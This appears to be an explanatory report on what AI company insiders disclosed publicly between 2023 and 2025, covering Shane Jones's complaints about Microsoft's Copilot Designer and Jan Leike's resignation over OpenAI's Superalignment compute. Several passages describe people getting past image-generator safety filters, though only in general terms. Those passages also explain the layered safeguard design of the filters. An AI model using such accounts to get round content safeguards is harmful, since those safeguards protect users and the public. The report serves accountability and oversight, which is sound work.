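# What AI Company Insiders Disclosed Publicly, 2023 to 2025

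## Who spoke out, and how to tell a hidden incident from a complaint about process

Between 2023 and 2025, current and former employees of several AI companies publicly criticised how their employers handled risk. Most had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Others came from Microsoft, which sells products built on OpenAI's models, and Google, including its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. They wrote to regulators, explained their resignations in public, signed an open letter, spoke to reporters and testified before the US Senate.

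Insiders' statements differ a good deal as evidence. If an insider says that a company hid a data theft, other people can investigate that event, but the complaint that a company cares too little about security is a judgement about how it works. The main question about these disclosures is how many exposed an event that could be investigated and how many gave a judgement about the way a company worked.

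### Timeline

- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google and warns of the dangers of AI.
- January 2024: Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, writes to US lawmakers about an OpenAI image generator.
- March 2024: Jones writes to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, about Microsoft's Copilot Designer.
- May 2024: Jan Leike, co-leader of an OpenAI team working on the control of very capable AI, resigns and posts his reasons.
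- May 2024: Reporters reveal the terms of the contracts that OpenAI gave to departing staff.
- 4 June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind sign *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
- June 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, tells reporters about a test of the GPT-4 model in India.
- July 2024: Unnamed insiders tell reporters about a 2023 break-in at OpenAI and about safety tests of its GPT-4o model.
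- July 2024: A complaint about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces securities law, becomes public.
- 17 September 2024: William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, testifies at a hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024).
- January 2025: Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, announces that he has left and criticises the pace of AI development.

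Nearly every entry concerns OpenAI or a product that uses its models. This reflects who spoke out, and it is a poor guide to which company ran the greatest risks.

### What staff can see and outsiders cannot

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law* describes these models as large systems trained on vast datasets and reused across many applications. In 2024 the leading developers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

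Anyone can try the finished product, but outsiders ordinarily cannot see how a model did in tests before its release, or who approved the launch and over whose objections. They also do not know how a company divides its computing power between safety research and new products, or how well it guards a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief could copy and run.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for what they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though part of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the list of companies. Training data and computing power were among the most opaque topics. Companies published many test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025),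 by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom appointed, listed ordinary ways to protect model weights, such as access controls, and found it unclear whether leading developers use them.

The value of an insider's view is debatable. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris guessed that working inside a frontier company would teach him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Shlegeris is a well-connected researcher, and his estimate applies to a period in which companies release models soon after training them. Earlier delays were longer. By his account, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its o1 model secret for ten months. He was also considering information that helps a safety researcher, mainly about training methods and model abilities. Most of that becomes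 public eventually, but a security breach that a company never announces may not.

Staff do not see everything either, because companies wall off some projects from each other. An employee can work at a company during a serious incident and never hear of it. Shlegeris thinks a technical employee probably knows enough to close more than half of the gap in knowledge between a researcher like him and the chief executive.

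In everyday use, a whistleblower is a person, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* lists three possible audiences, which are the employer, a government body and the public. Legal definitions are narrower. Under the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a whistleblower must voluntarily give the agency original information, in writing, about a possible breach of federal securities law. The person need not have worked at the company, but talking only to a newspaper does not qualify.

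California, where most American frontier companies have their headquarters, has long protected employees who report a breach of the law to the government or inside the company. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, illustrates a gap in that protection with a hypothetical case. Testing shows that a model can, with a little coaxing, help someone make biological weapons, and the company releases it anyway. If the release is legal, the statute does not protect a tester who alerts the government. So a person in the timeline could be a whistleblower in the everyday sense without legally counting as one.

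### What companies had to report in 2023 and 2024

Few laws required companies to report what their staff knew. The main American requirement came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (text on govinfo.gov) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use" models, those with serious potential for military or criminal use. The companies had to describe their training plans, their security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. These reports went only to the government.

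Until the department set its own conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The developer AI21 Labs reported to the transparency index in 2024 that training its model took 6 × 10^23 operations, about 1/170 of the general threshold. The law firm Covington advised in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the requirements might not affect most AI systems.

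The list covered plans, defences and test results. It had no item for accidents, break-ins or launches that skipped the company's own review, though it may have covered a theft that changed who possessed the weights.

Even this duty stayed provisional. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a proposed permanent rule on 9 September 2024, after a pilot survey. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

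California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, and it set up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026, which is after every disclosure in the timeline. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to makers of general-purpose models in August 2025.

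General laws still applied, such as California's data breach statute, which requires a business to notify residents when an intruder takes certain personal information. That duty would cover a theft of customer records but not a theft of research notes alone. Companies had also made voluntary promises, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments they signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

In the United States, aircraft incidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, and a national database collects reports of bad reactions to vaccines. The closest equivalent for AI that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes is a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It relies mainly on the press, so an event that no reporter hears about is unlikely to appear there. A frontier company in 2024 could therefore keep a serious event secret without breaking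 the law, and an insider who revealed it might be disclosing something the company had no legal duty to disclose.

### Five categories, and the questions that separate them

The disclosures fall into five categories, which depend on what the insider describes and not on how alarming it sounds.

- A concealed incident is a datable event, known to the company, that caused harm or broke a safety or security rule, and that the company withheld from the public or from a body entitled to know.
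- A concealed hazard is a dangerous condition, such as an unfixed security hole, that the company kept quiet and that has caused no known event.
- A concealed practice is a standing policy or contract term that the company keeps from public view.
- An unmet commitment is a public promise that the company did not keep.
- A process concern is a judgement that the company's priorities, reviews or culture are inadequate, with no particular event named.

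English judges draw a similar line, because the law there protects a worker only for disclosing "information" that tends to show one of a list of wrongs. In the Court of Appeal's *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), Lord Justice Sales used a hospital example from an earlier case. "The wards have not been cleaned for the past two weeks" counts as information, but "You are not complying with Health and Safety requirements" is too general. He said that information can also be an accusation, as the remark about the wards would be if the hospital denied it, but that a disclosure needs "sufficient factual content and specificity". Karen Kilraine, who worked in education, lost on her complaint of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour" because she hadn't described any of them.

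American law makes a similar distinction for federal employees. According to a ruling reproduced on FindLaw, a complaint about a lawful policy decision is protected only if the employee reasonably believes that it reveals a breach of law or "a substantial and specific danger" to the public.

Readers can tell a hidden incident from a complaint about process by asking whether the disclosure gives a date or period, whether the company knew, who was not told, whether there was harm or a broken rule, and whether anyone else can check the account.

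The question about time has to allow for periods as well as single days. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known whistleblowers from other fields, at least 90% of them insiders. In 80% of the cases the wrongdoing was ongoing, and where its end was known, it had typically lasted about three years. The sample is small and leans towards famous cases, but it suggests that some serious disclosures won't come with a single date.

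A company can only hide an incident it knows about. An email to a manager or an entry in a security log is better evidence of that knowledge than an insider's impression that everyone knew. The accusation "they hid it" can also mean different things, because a company may have told its board but not its customers, or a regulator but not the public.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, distinguishes an AI incident, which leads to actual harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm, and counts near misses as hazards. The category of concealed incident also includes a near miss if it broke a safety or security rule on a known occasion. The rule need not be a law. The California working group observed that a company may do nothing illegal when it releases a model without following its own safety policy, but the release still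 breaks a rule.

SEC staff are more likely to pursue a tip that names the people involved, gives examples of particular transactions or points to internal documents. The same details help a reporter or a rival expert check a claim.

An invented company, Fernhill, shows how far wording alone can move a complaint. An employee is worried that outsiders can reach the weights of Fernhill's model, and could put it in any of these ways:

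- Concealed incident: "On 3 March a former contractor copied the weights through an account that should have closed in January. Security staff logged it two days later. Managers decided not to tell our customers, whose contracts entitle them to hear of any breach."
- Concealed hazard: "Former contractors' accounts still open the store that holds the weights. Security staff reported this in January, and managers have neither fixed it nor told customers. We have found no sign that anyone has used the accounts."
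- Concealed practice: "A written instruction, which nobody outside Fernhill has seen, keeps contractors' accounts open for ninety days after they leave."
- Unmet commitment: "Fernhill promised on its website that outside auditors would check access to the weights by June. It is September and no auditor has come."
- Process concern: "Fernhill puts launches ahead of security, and managers do not take the protection of the weights seriously."

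| Category | Date or period? | Did Fernhill know? | Who was not told? | Harm or broken rule? | How could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed incident | 3 March | Yes, from 5 March | Customers | Unauthorised copying | Read the access logs |
| Concealed hazard | Since January | Yes, from January | Customers | No known harm | Try an old account, with permission |
| Concealed practice | While the instruction stands | Yes, it wrote the instruction | Everyone outside | None needed | Read the instruction |
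| Unmet commitment | June deadline | Yes, it made the promise | Possibly nobody | A broken promise | Ask for the audit report |
| Process concern | None | No stated fact to know | Nobody in particular | None named | Ask colleagues whether they agree |

The categories apply to statements, and one speaker may make several kinds in a single letter. They also don't establish what happened. An employee who knows about the copying on 3 March, but has signed a nondisclosure agreement (a contract that forbids a person to reveal specified information), may feel safe saying only that Fernhill neglects security. A colleague who knows of no particular incident could say the same thing, and a reader couldn't tell the two statements apart. A vague complaint is therefore weak evidence either way about whether an incident took place. A precise complaint may still be false, but if it is, it is easier to disprove.

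The categories also don't rank disclosures by seriousness. A minor breach of a security rule on a specific day can be a concealed incident, but some of the worst corporate concealment can't be tied to a single date. For decades, tobacco companies publicly stressed doubt about whether smoking was harmful while their own research confirmed that it was.

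## Product tests anyone could repeat: Shane Jones and Microsoft's Copilot Designer

Shane Jones was a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft when he began testing DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that generates images from text. Microsoft used the model in a consumer tool called Bing Image Creator, which it later renamed Copilot Designer. Jones had worked at the company for about six years and had no part in developing the tool, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). His job did involve AI products for retail customers, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press in *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*.

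Jones did the testing in his spare time. A CNN report carried by the broadcaster WHDH made red-teaming sound like part of his duties, but he called it "personal" work. Nothing in his letters suggests that he needed access the public lacked, and anyone with the tool could type in the same words.

### December 2023: a bug report and a deleted letter

*Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), Jones's March complaint to Microsoft's board, includes as attachments his earlier letters and a post he had written for colleagues.

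On 1 December 2023, Jones told his managers that he had found a way around some of DALL-E 3's safeguards. They sent him to Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents, and security staff replied the same day. According to the text Jones gave GeekWire, a technology news site, the staff said that they monitored Microsoft's own network and accounts for threats, and that his report didn't seem to affect either. They suggested OpenAI's website and closed the case.

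Jones sent the details to OpenAI on 9 December and heard nothing. On the morning of 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3 in all of its products. He wrote that the flaw could still be exploited that morning. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board, so Jones told his managers about the letter. Shortly afterwards, by his account, his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete the post immediately and would email its reasons. Jones deleted it. He says the email never came, though he asked for an explanation repeatedly over the next month.

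The account of the takedown comes from Jones alone. He heard the demand from his manager, not from the lawyers, and his letters quote no written order. Microsoft didn't deny his account in its statements to GeekWire and other outlets, but those statements don't mention the deleted post.

### January to March 2024: letters to officials

In late January 2024, explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group and reported that its members commonly used Microsoft's Designer, among other tools. On 30 January, Jones wrote to Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith, and Bob Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington state, where Microsoft is based. He described the Swift images as the kind of abuse he had feared. He also asked the government to set up a way to report AI risks, with protection for employees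 who used it.

Microsoft said it had found no evidence that Designer made the Swift images, according to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*, but it tightened the tool's safeguards. Even if the group did use Designer, no public evidence shows that it used the technique Jones had found.

In February Jones met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. On 14 February he posted a long message on an internal Microsoft forum for reaching senior leaders, calling for the company to take Copilot Designer off the market while fixing it. By his count, the post drew more than 70,000 views. He also met senior managers responsible for the tool. Microsoft kept the tool on sale, and on 6 March he wrote to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and to a committee of Microsoft's board.

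In December, Jones had wanted OpenAI to withdraw its model everywhere, including from ChatGPT. By March, his complaint was mostly about Microsoft's product. He told O'Brien that month that the model was still the "core issue", but that ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of the problems in Copilot Designer.

### The bypass that both companies dispute

Jones made two technical claims, supported by very different evidence. His December report concerned users deliberately bypassing the safeguards to make forbidden pictures. His letters responsibly describe the technique only in general terms, but this means readers can't test it.

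Both companies rejected the claim. OpenAI told GeekWire that it had investigated as soon as it received the report and that the technique "does not bypass our safety systems". Microsoft said Jones's techniques had not bypassed the safety filters in any of its image products. Jones stood by his report and offered that evening to help OpenAI fix the flaw.

Jones and OpenAI may disagree partly because the safeguards have several layers. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the model's risks released with it, describes them. OpenAI filtered the most explicit pictures out of the training data. When a user types a request into ChatGPT, blocklists and classifiers (programs trained to sort acceptable material from unacceptable) screen the text, and ChatGPT rewrites the request before passing it on. Another classifier then examines the finished picture and can block it. A trick might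 therefore get past the text checks but not the picture check. Jones claimed to have bypassed "some of the guardrails", while OpenAI was talking about its system as a whole.

That can't be the full explanation, because Jones also wrote that the flaw let him create disturbing, violent images. If so, the last layer hadn't stopped them. Neither company's statement described its investigation in detail, so an outsider has no good way to tell who was right.

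Other people got round the filters in Microsoft's tool in other ways. In October 2023, *The Folly of DALL-E*, by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, showed that simple prompts could still produce pictures of terrorist groups that seemed to break Microsoft's policy. Later that year the artist Josh McDuffie used special prompts to make gory pictures of politicians. He submitted his prompt to a Microsoft programme that pays for reports of AI flaws, but the company rejected it, saying it was not a security vulnerability, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft Bing Image Creator generates images of politicians' mangled heads*.

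Those cases make Jones's claim more plausible but don't confirm it. They also suggest why his first report had no effect. A security team looks for intruders in its systems and may not see a filter that lets through a horrible picture as its problem.

### Harmless prompts and the pictures they produced

Jones also said that Copilot Designer sometimes added sexual or violent material that the user had not asked for, a claim that is much easier to check. His main example was the prompt "car accident". In his February post, he described one image of a woman kneeling in front of the car in only her underwear, and several others of women in lingerie sitting on the bonnet or walking past.

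CNBC reporters then tried the standard version of the tool and recreated nearly every scenario Jones had described, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*.

| Prompt | Pictures | Did the user ask for it? | After Microsoft's changes in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| "car accident" | Women in underwear beside wrecked cars | No | CNBC got similar pictures from "automobile accident" |
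| "pro choice" | Demons eating infants; Darth Vader with a drill to a baby's head | No, though the topic is divisive | Blocked |
| Teenagers playing "assassins" with assault rifles | Realistic pictures of armed teenagers | Largely yes | Blocked |

The prompt "car accident" is the best evidence, because it produced images featuring lingerie that the user hadn't asked for. A user who asks for teenagers with rifles gets roughly what the prompt describes, so the complaint there is that Microsoft should have refused the request. Jones's letter to the FTC also listed underage drinking, drug use, political bias, religion and misuse of trademarks, and a reader could agree with him about some of these without being concerned about the rest.

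Avram Piltch, an editor at the computer hardware site Tom's Hardware, found more examples with his own prompts. In an opinion piece, *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*, he described typing "Jewish boss" several times and getting a series of antisemitic stereotypes, including one man with pointed ears and an evil grin.

None of these tests shows how often the tool failed. Jones sent the board a link to more than 200 troubling pictures but did not say how many he had made in total. OpenAI had measured a similar problem before releasing DALL-E 3. Its system card reported that an early version occasionally made suggestive pictures, especially of women, from innocent prompts such as one about a person enjoying a picnic. OpenAI put the rate for the released version at 0.7% on a set of prompts chosen to provoke the fault. CNBC's success hints that Microsoft's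 tool did worse than that on Jones's prompts, but the reporters knew which words to try, and OpenAI had tested its own system, not Microsoft's.

Jones used the same system card to argue that both companies had known about the problem before the launch. He quoted the passage on the early version but left out the 0.7% figure that comes shortly afterwards. Together, the passage and the figure show that OpenAI had seen the fault and believed it had nearly eliminated it, but they don't show that Microsoft expected the fault in its own product.

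Jones's own reports are better evidence of what Microsoft knew. By 14 February he had sent examples to the company's Office of Responsible AI and described the "car accident" pictures on a forum that tens of thousands of colleagues read.

### What Jones asked for, and what he got

Jones first wanted Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer. When it refused, he suggested adding a warning to the product and changing the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". He asked the FTC to help inform the public, especially parents and teachers, and to work with companies on disclosing risks. He did not ask the agency to fine Microsoft or order the tool off the market.

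Jones asked Microsoft's board for three independent inquiries. The first would examine whether Microsoft's legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him delete his letter. The second would examine why managers kept marketing AI products without telling customers about known risks, and the third would review how Microsoft handled internal reports of AI problems.

Jones had details on that last subject that only an employee was likely to have. He wrote that emails to the Office of Responsible AI's address for reporting concerns went to five people, and that senders got no tracking number. A senior leader on Copilot Designer had told him that the office didn't forward reports about the product to his team. Jones also alleged to CNBC that the Copilot team received more than 1,000 complaints a day and lacked the resources to investigate them all.

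Microsoft said in January that it had "robust internal reporting channels" and had recommended them to Jones. Jones replied that he had used them, and shared the reply from 1 December. Microsoft then added to its statement that it had encouraged him to go to OpenAI because his report concerned an OpenAI product, and that a senior Microsoft product leader had also passed on his feedback. The addition fits Jones's account better than the original statement did.

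In March, Microsoft repeated the point about its channels and said it appreciated employees' efforts to test its technology. It didn't dispute the pictures in its full statement, which appears in Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes*.

By 8 March, two days after the letters and CNBC's report, Microsoft had blocked the terms "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis, along with requests for images of teenagers with assault rifles. Users also saw a warning that they could lose access after repeated violations. The South African technology site Stuff (2024) tried three of the prompts and confirmed that they were blocked. A Microsoft spokesperson described the changes as part of the company's continuous adjustments and did not credit Jones. But Jones had been complaining inside the company for three months,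 and the timing makes it hard to believe that the letters and press coverage played no part.

The changes were also narrow. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing*, CNBC typed "automobile accident" and still got women in "revealing, lacy clothing" on top of battered cars. The site's writer found that the tool refused those two words alone but produced pictures when he put them in a polite question, though none showed such women. Blocking "pro choice" and "pro life" keeps the tool from illustrating the subject but doesn't fix whatever made it draw demons. Neither The Decoder nor Windows Central mentioned a new age rating or a notice for parents among the changes.

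The FTC confirmed that it had the letter, but its director of public affairs, Douglas Farrar, had no further comment for Axios' *Whistleblowers call out AI's flaws* (2024). As of 2026, there is no public sign that the commission or Microsoft's board acted on what Jones sent them. The FTC usually keeps its inquiries confidential, so it may have looked into the matter privately.

The commission did open a large antitrust investigation of Microsoft in November 2024, but nothing public connects it with Jones. It covers cloud computing and software licensing, among other businesses, according to Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024). *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) reported that the investigation was continuing in March 2025.

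### Would any image generator have failed?

A defender of Microsoft could reply that Jones had found an ordinary weakness of a new technology, since every image generator produces something offensive if enough people try. Around the same time, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after it drew people of colour in Nazi uniforms.

This reply answers the bypass claim well, since a determined user will probably find a gap in any filter, and OpenAI admitted in its system card that checking a prompt's words was a weak defence on its own. But it is a poor answer to the "car accident" prompt, where the user isn't trying to get around the filter.

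It also overlooks the comparison with ChatGPT, which ran on the same model. If ChatGPT's safeguards dealt with many of the problems, as Jones said, then some of the failures came from the system Microsoft built around the model rather than the model itself. The system card offers a possible reason. ChatGPT expands a vague request into a detailed prompt, which leaves less for the image model to fill in. When OpenAI's classifier detects a suggestive image, the system reruns the prompt and steers away from that kind of result.

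Piltch also thought Microsoft's tool had fewer guardrails than some competitors. His tests mostly used copyrighted characters, which the tool readily drew smoking or taking drugs. Neither he nor Jones gave failure counts for the different products, so the comparison is only an informed impression.

Even if every generator failed equally often, that would be a reason to raise the age ratings on all of them, including Microsoft's app.

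The seriousness of the harm is harder to judge. Jones called DALL-E 3 a "public safety risk", a strong term for a model that produces offensive pictures. He argued as a parent that realistic images of armed teenagers damage children, and OpenAI's system card cites studies linking images that objectify women to harm to the wellbeing of women and girls. Neither point shows that Copilot Designer harmed any particular person.

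### What only an insider could add

The tool's faults were already known when Jones went public. Bellingcat had written about its weak moderation within days of OpenAI's system card. The OECD's *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023), an entry in its monitor based on press reports, had classed the use of the tool to make racist and antisemitic propaganda as an AI incident. Piltch had published his first tests in January.

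Jones added evidence of what Microsoft knew and when. Outsiders could show that the tool made harmful images, but they couldn't tell whether managers knew about the problem. Jones could give the dates of his reports, name the office that received them, and say that managers had rejected both his request to withdraw the tool and his milder proposals. The app remained rated for everyone throughout this period.

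He also pointed to Microsoft's Super Bowl advertisement for Copilot, whose slogan was "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." The slogan is weaker evidence than the rating because it describes only who can use Copilot, not what they will see.

The pictures therefore come closest to a concealed hazard, although anyone could find the fault by typing two words. The term fits better if we mean concealed from parents, who would see the age rating and were unlikely to have read Bellingcat. The complaint about the reporting system is a process concern, but it is easier to check than most because an investigator could count the people on the email list and ask what happened to their messages.

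The demand on 14 December 2023 that Jones delete his LinkedIn letter was not a concealed incident by the definition used for the other disclosures. Jones named no safety rule that the demand broke, and he could show no harm that came from it. Daniel Kokotajlo did name such a rule a few months later, when he described Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. The demand is still the part of Jones's story that most resembles a hidden event, because it has a specific date and the public learned of it only from him.

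## Statements on leaving: Jan Leike and others who resigned

Shane Jones still worked at Microsoft when he wrote to the FTC, but most of the other people named in the timeline spoke after leaving, and several used their departures to make their point. The best-known is Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much more capable than people.

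Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. Almost at once, Leike posted "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). He explained his decision in a series of posts on X on 17 May.

### What Leike claimed

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. Emails or minutes could confirm the disagreement, but he named no meeting or decision. He thought several subjects deserved more effort, including security, monitoring and the effects of AI on society, which is a matter of judgement. He also doubted that OpenAI was on course to solve these problems, which is a forecast.

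His claim about computing power, or "compute", is much easier to check. He wrote that for the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter. The company should therefore have records of what the team asked for and what it received. Leike gave no figures and didn't mention that OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its compute to the problem his team worked on, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: Exodus*, summarised him as saying that the company had dishonoured this commitment.

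Leike's line that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" made headlines, and Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported it that day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns*. The part about culture is a judgement, and Leike didn't name a skipped review or a shortened test that could have made the part about processes a statement of fact. He dated the decline only to "the past years", so a reader can't tell whether he had a particular launch in mind.

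He added that building machines smarter than people is inherently dangerous. OpenAI had already warned in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), its announcement of the team, that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could lead to human extinction. Leike disagreed with the company about how much of its resources should go toward addressing that danger.

Most of what Leike wrote is therefore a concern about process. The compute shortage could be evidence that a commitment was not met, but only when compared with the 2023 promise.

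### How Altman and Brockman replied

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike the same day that the company had a lot more to do, and said it would do it. On 18 May, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, posted a longer joint reply, which was copied to a software forum as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks, called for international governance of AI before that was popular, and helped pioneer ways of testing systems for catastrophic risks. They promised to raise the standard of safety work with each new model, and accepted that this might delay releases.

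Neither man disputed Leike's claim that the team had run short of compute, though it was the only claim in his posts that OpenAI could have answered with a number. They also didn't mention the 20% promise. Executives have good reasons not to argue in public with a colleague who has just left, so their silence isn't an admission.

Mowshowitz thought the longer reply said nothing new. Kahn noticed a shift in emphasis towards testing models OpenAI was already building and away from theoretical work on making later, more powerful ones safe. OpenAI had created the Superalignment team for those later models. But Altman and Brockman also wrote that safety research would continue on different timescales, so they hadn't openly abandoned the team's subject.

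### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

OpenAI worded its promise in two ways in the same announcement. Near the top, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort, and further down it said it was dedicating the same 20% "over the next four years".

Leike gave two long interviews about the plan that summer. He told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the team hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a huge scale. He described this as turning compute into alignment, so the promise of compute was central to the strategy. He said OpenAI had chosen 20% because it was large enough to show that the company was serious. A much larger share might have left too little for training new models.

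Leike told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "secured" meant all the compute OpenAI could use then plus everything it had ordered, which suggests a fixed quantity. Some readers thought OpenAI had promised more. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of everything the company would acquire by 2027. Filan asked whether the proportion would hold as OpenAI bought more, and Leike said it depended on how things went.

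The timing was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the reading matters. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and the company's total capacity then doubled each year.

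| Year | Whole company | 20% of the 2023 stock, every year | 20% of the growing total | 5% of the 2023 stock, every year | 20% of one year's stock, mostly in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 40 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 400 | 20 | 80 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 800 | 20 | 160 | 5 | 17 |
| Total | 1,500 | 80 | 300 | 20 | 20 |

Over four years, a share of the growing total is worth almost four times as much as the same share of the 2023 stock. By the fourth year, a fixed 20 units is only 2.5% of what the company uses. One of Wiblin's listeners had raised this worry, asking whether OpenAI was increasing its spending on making models more capable much faster than its spending on alignment. Leike replied that the new commitment was better compared with earlier investment in alignment, and that it was far more than three times as large.

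However, whether the stock was fixed or growing hardly matters for judging what happened by May 2024, because the team lasted about ten months and both readings give 20 units in the first year. The schedule matters much more, because it could make the first year's share 20 units, 5 or only 1.

It was also unclear which teams would use the compute. Leike told Wiblin that OpenAI had allocated it to the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and OpenAI said in its announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI could therefore count alignment work done elsewhere in the company, though it would have to identify that work.

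### What the team received

Four days after Leike's explanation, Kahn published an account based on about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They all said the team had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

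Five of the sources supported Leike's account, saying the shortage worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never came back to work, which left the team without the only member influential enough to win arguments about compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Although the sources disagreed about the cause of the shortage, they agreed on its size.

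Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, which OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk if they criticised the company. The news site TechCrunch had also reported that the company often denied the team's requests, according to a passage quoted in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a log of that week's events. TechCrunch's source was someone from the team who may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent.

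Almost two years later, in April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI that drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents. According to Tech Brew, the magazine reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. If that figure comes from the documents and not from interviews, it is better evidence than anything available in 2024.

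OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Tech Brew reported no denial of the later figure. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing what it spent on the problem.

Whether the company broke its promise depends on what the promise meant. If it meant 20% a year from the beginning, 1% to 2% was between a twentieth and a tenth of what was due. It also falls short of 5% a year, and satisfies only the reading in the table that leaves nearly everything to the fourth year, which ends in July 2027.

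OpenAI had some reason to provide the compute slowly at first. Some of it was still on order in July 2023, and Leike told Wiblin that none of his team's methods was ready to run at full scale. He told Filan that they might need much less than 20%. But the team kept asking for more compute, which suggests it had a use for it. Leike had also expected that a good plan would get his team even more than the original 20% if needed. And it is hard to believe that OpenAI was saving the compute for later, because it disbanded the group it had called its "chief basic research bet" on the problem.

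The promise is best described as an unmet commitment rather than a concealed incident. The evidence that it went unmet is strong but largely anonymous. Managers presumably refused each request for chips on a specific date, but refusing such a request does not break a safety rule.

### The end of the Superalignment team

After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the team's remaining members, of whom there were about 25, that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other parts of the company. Leike and Sutskever had given themselves four years to solve the problem.

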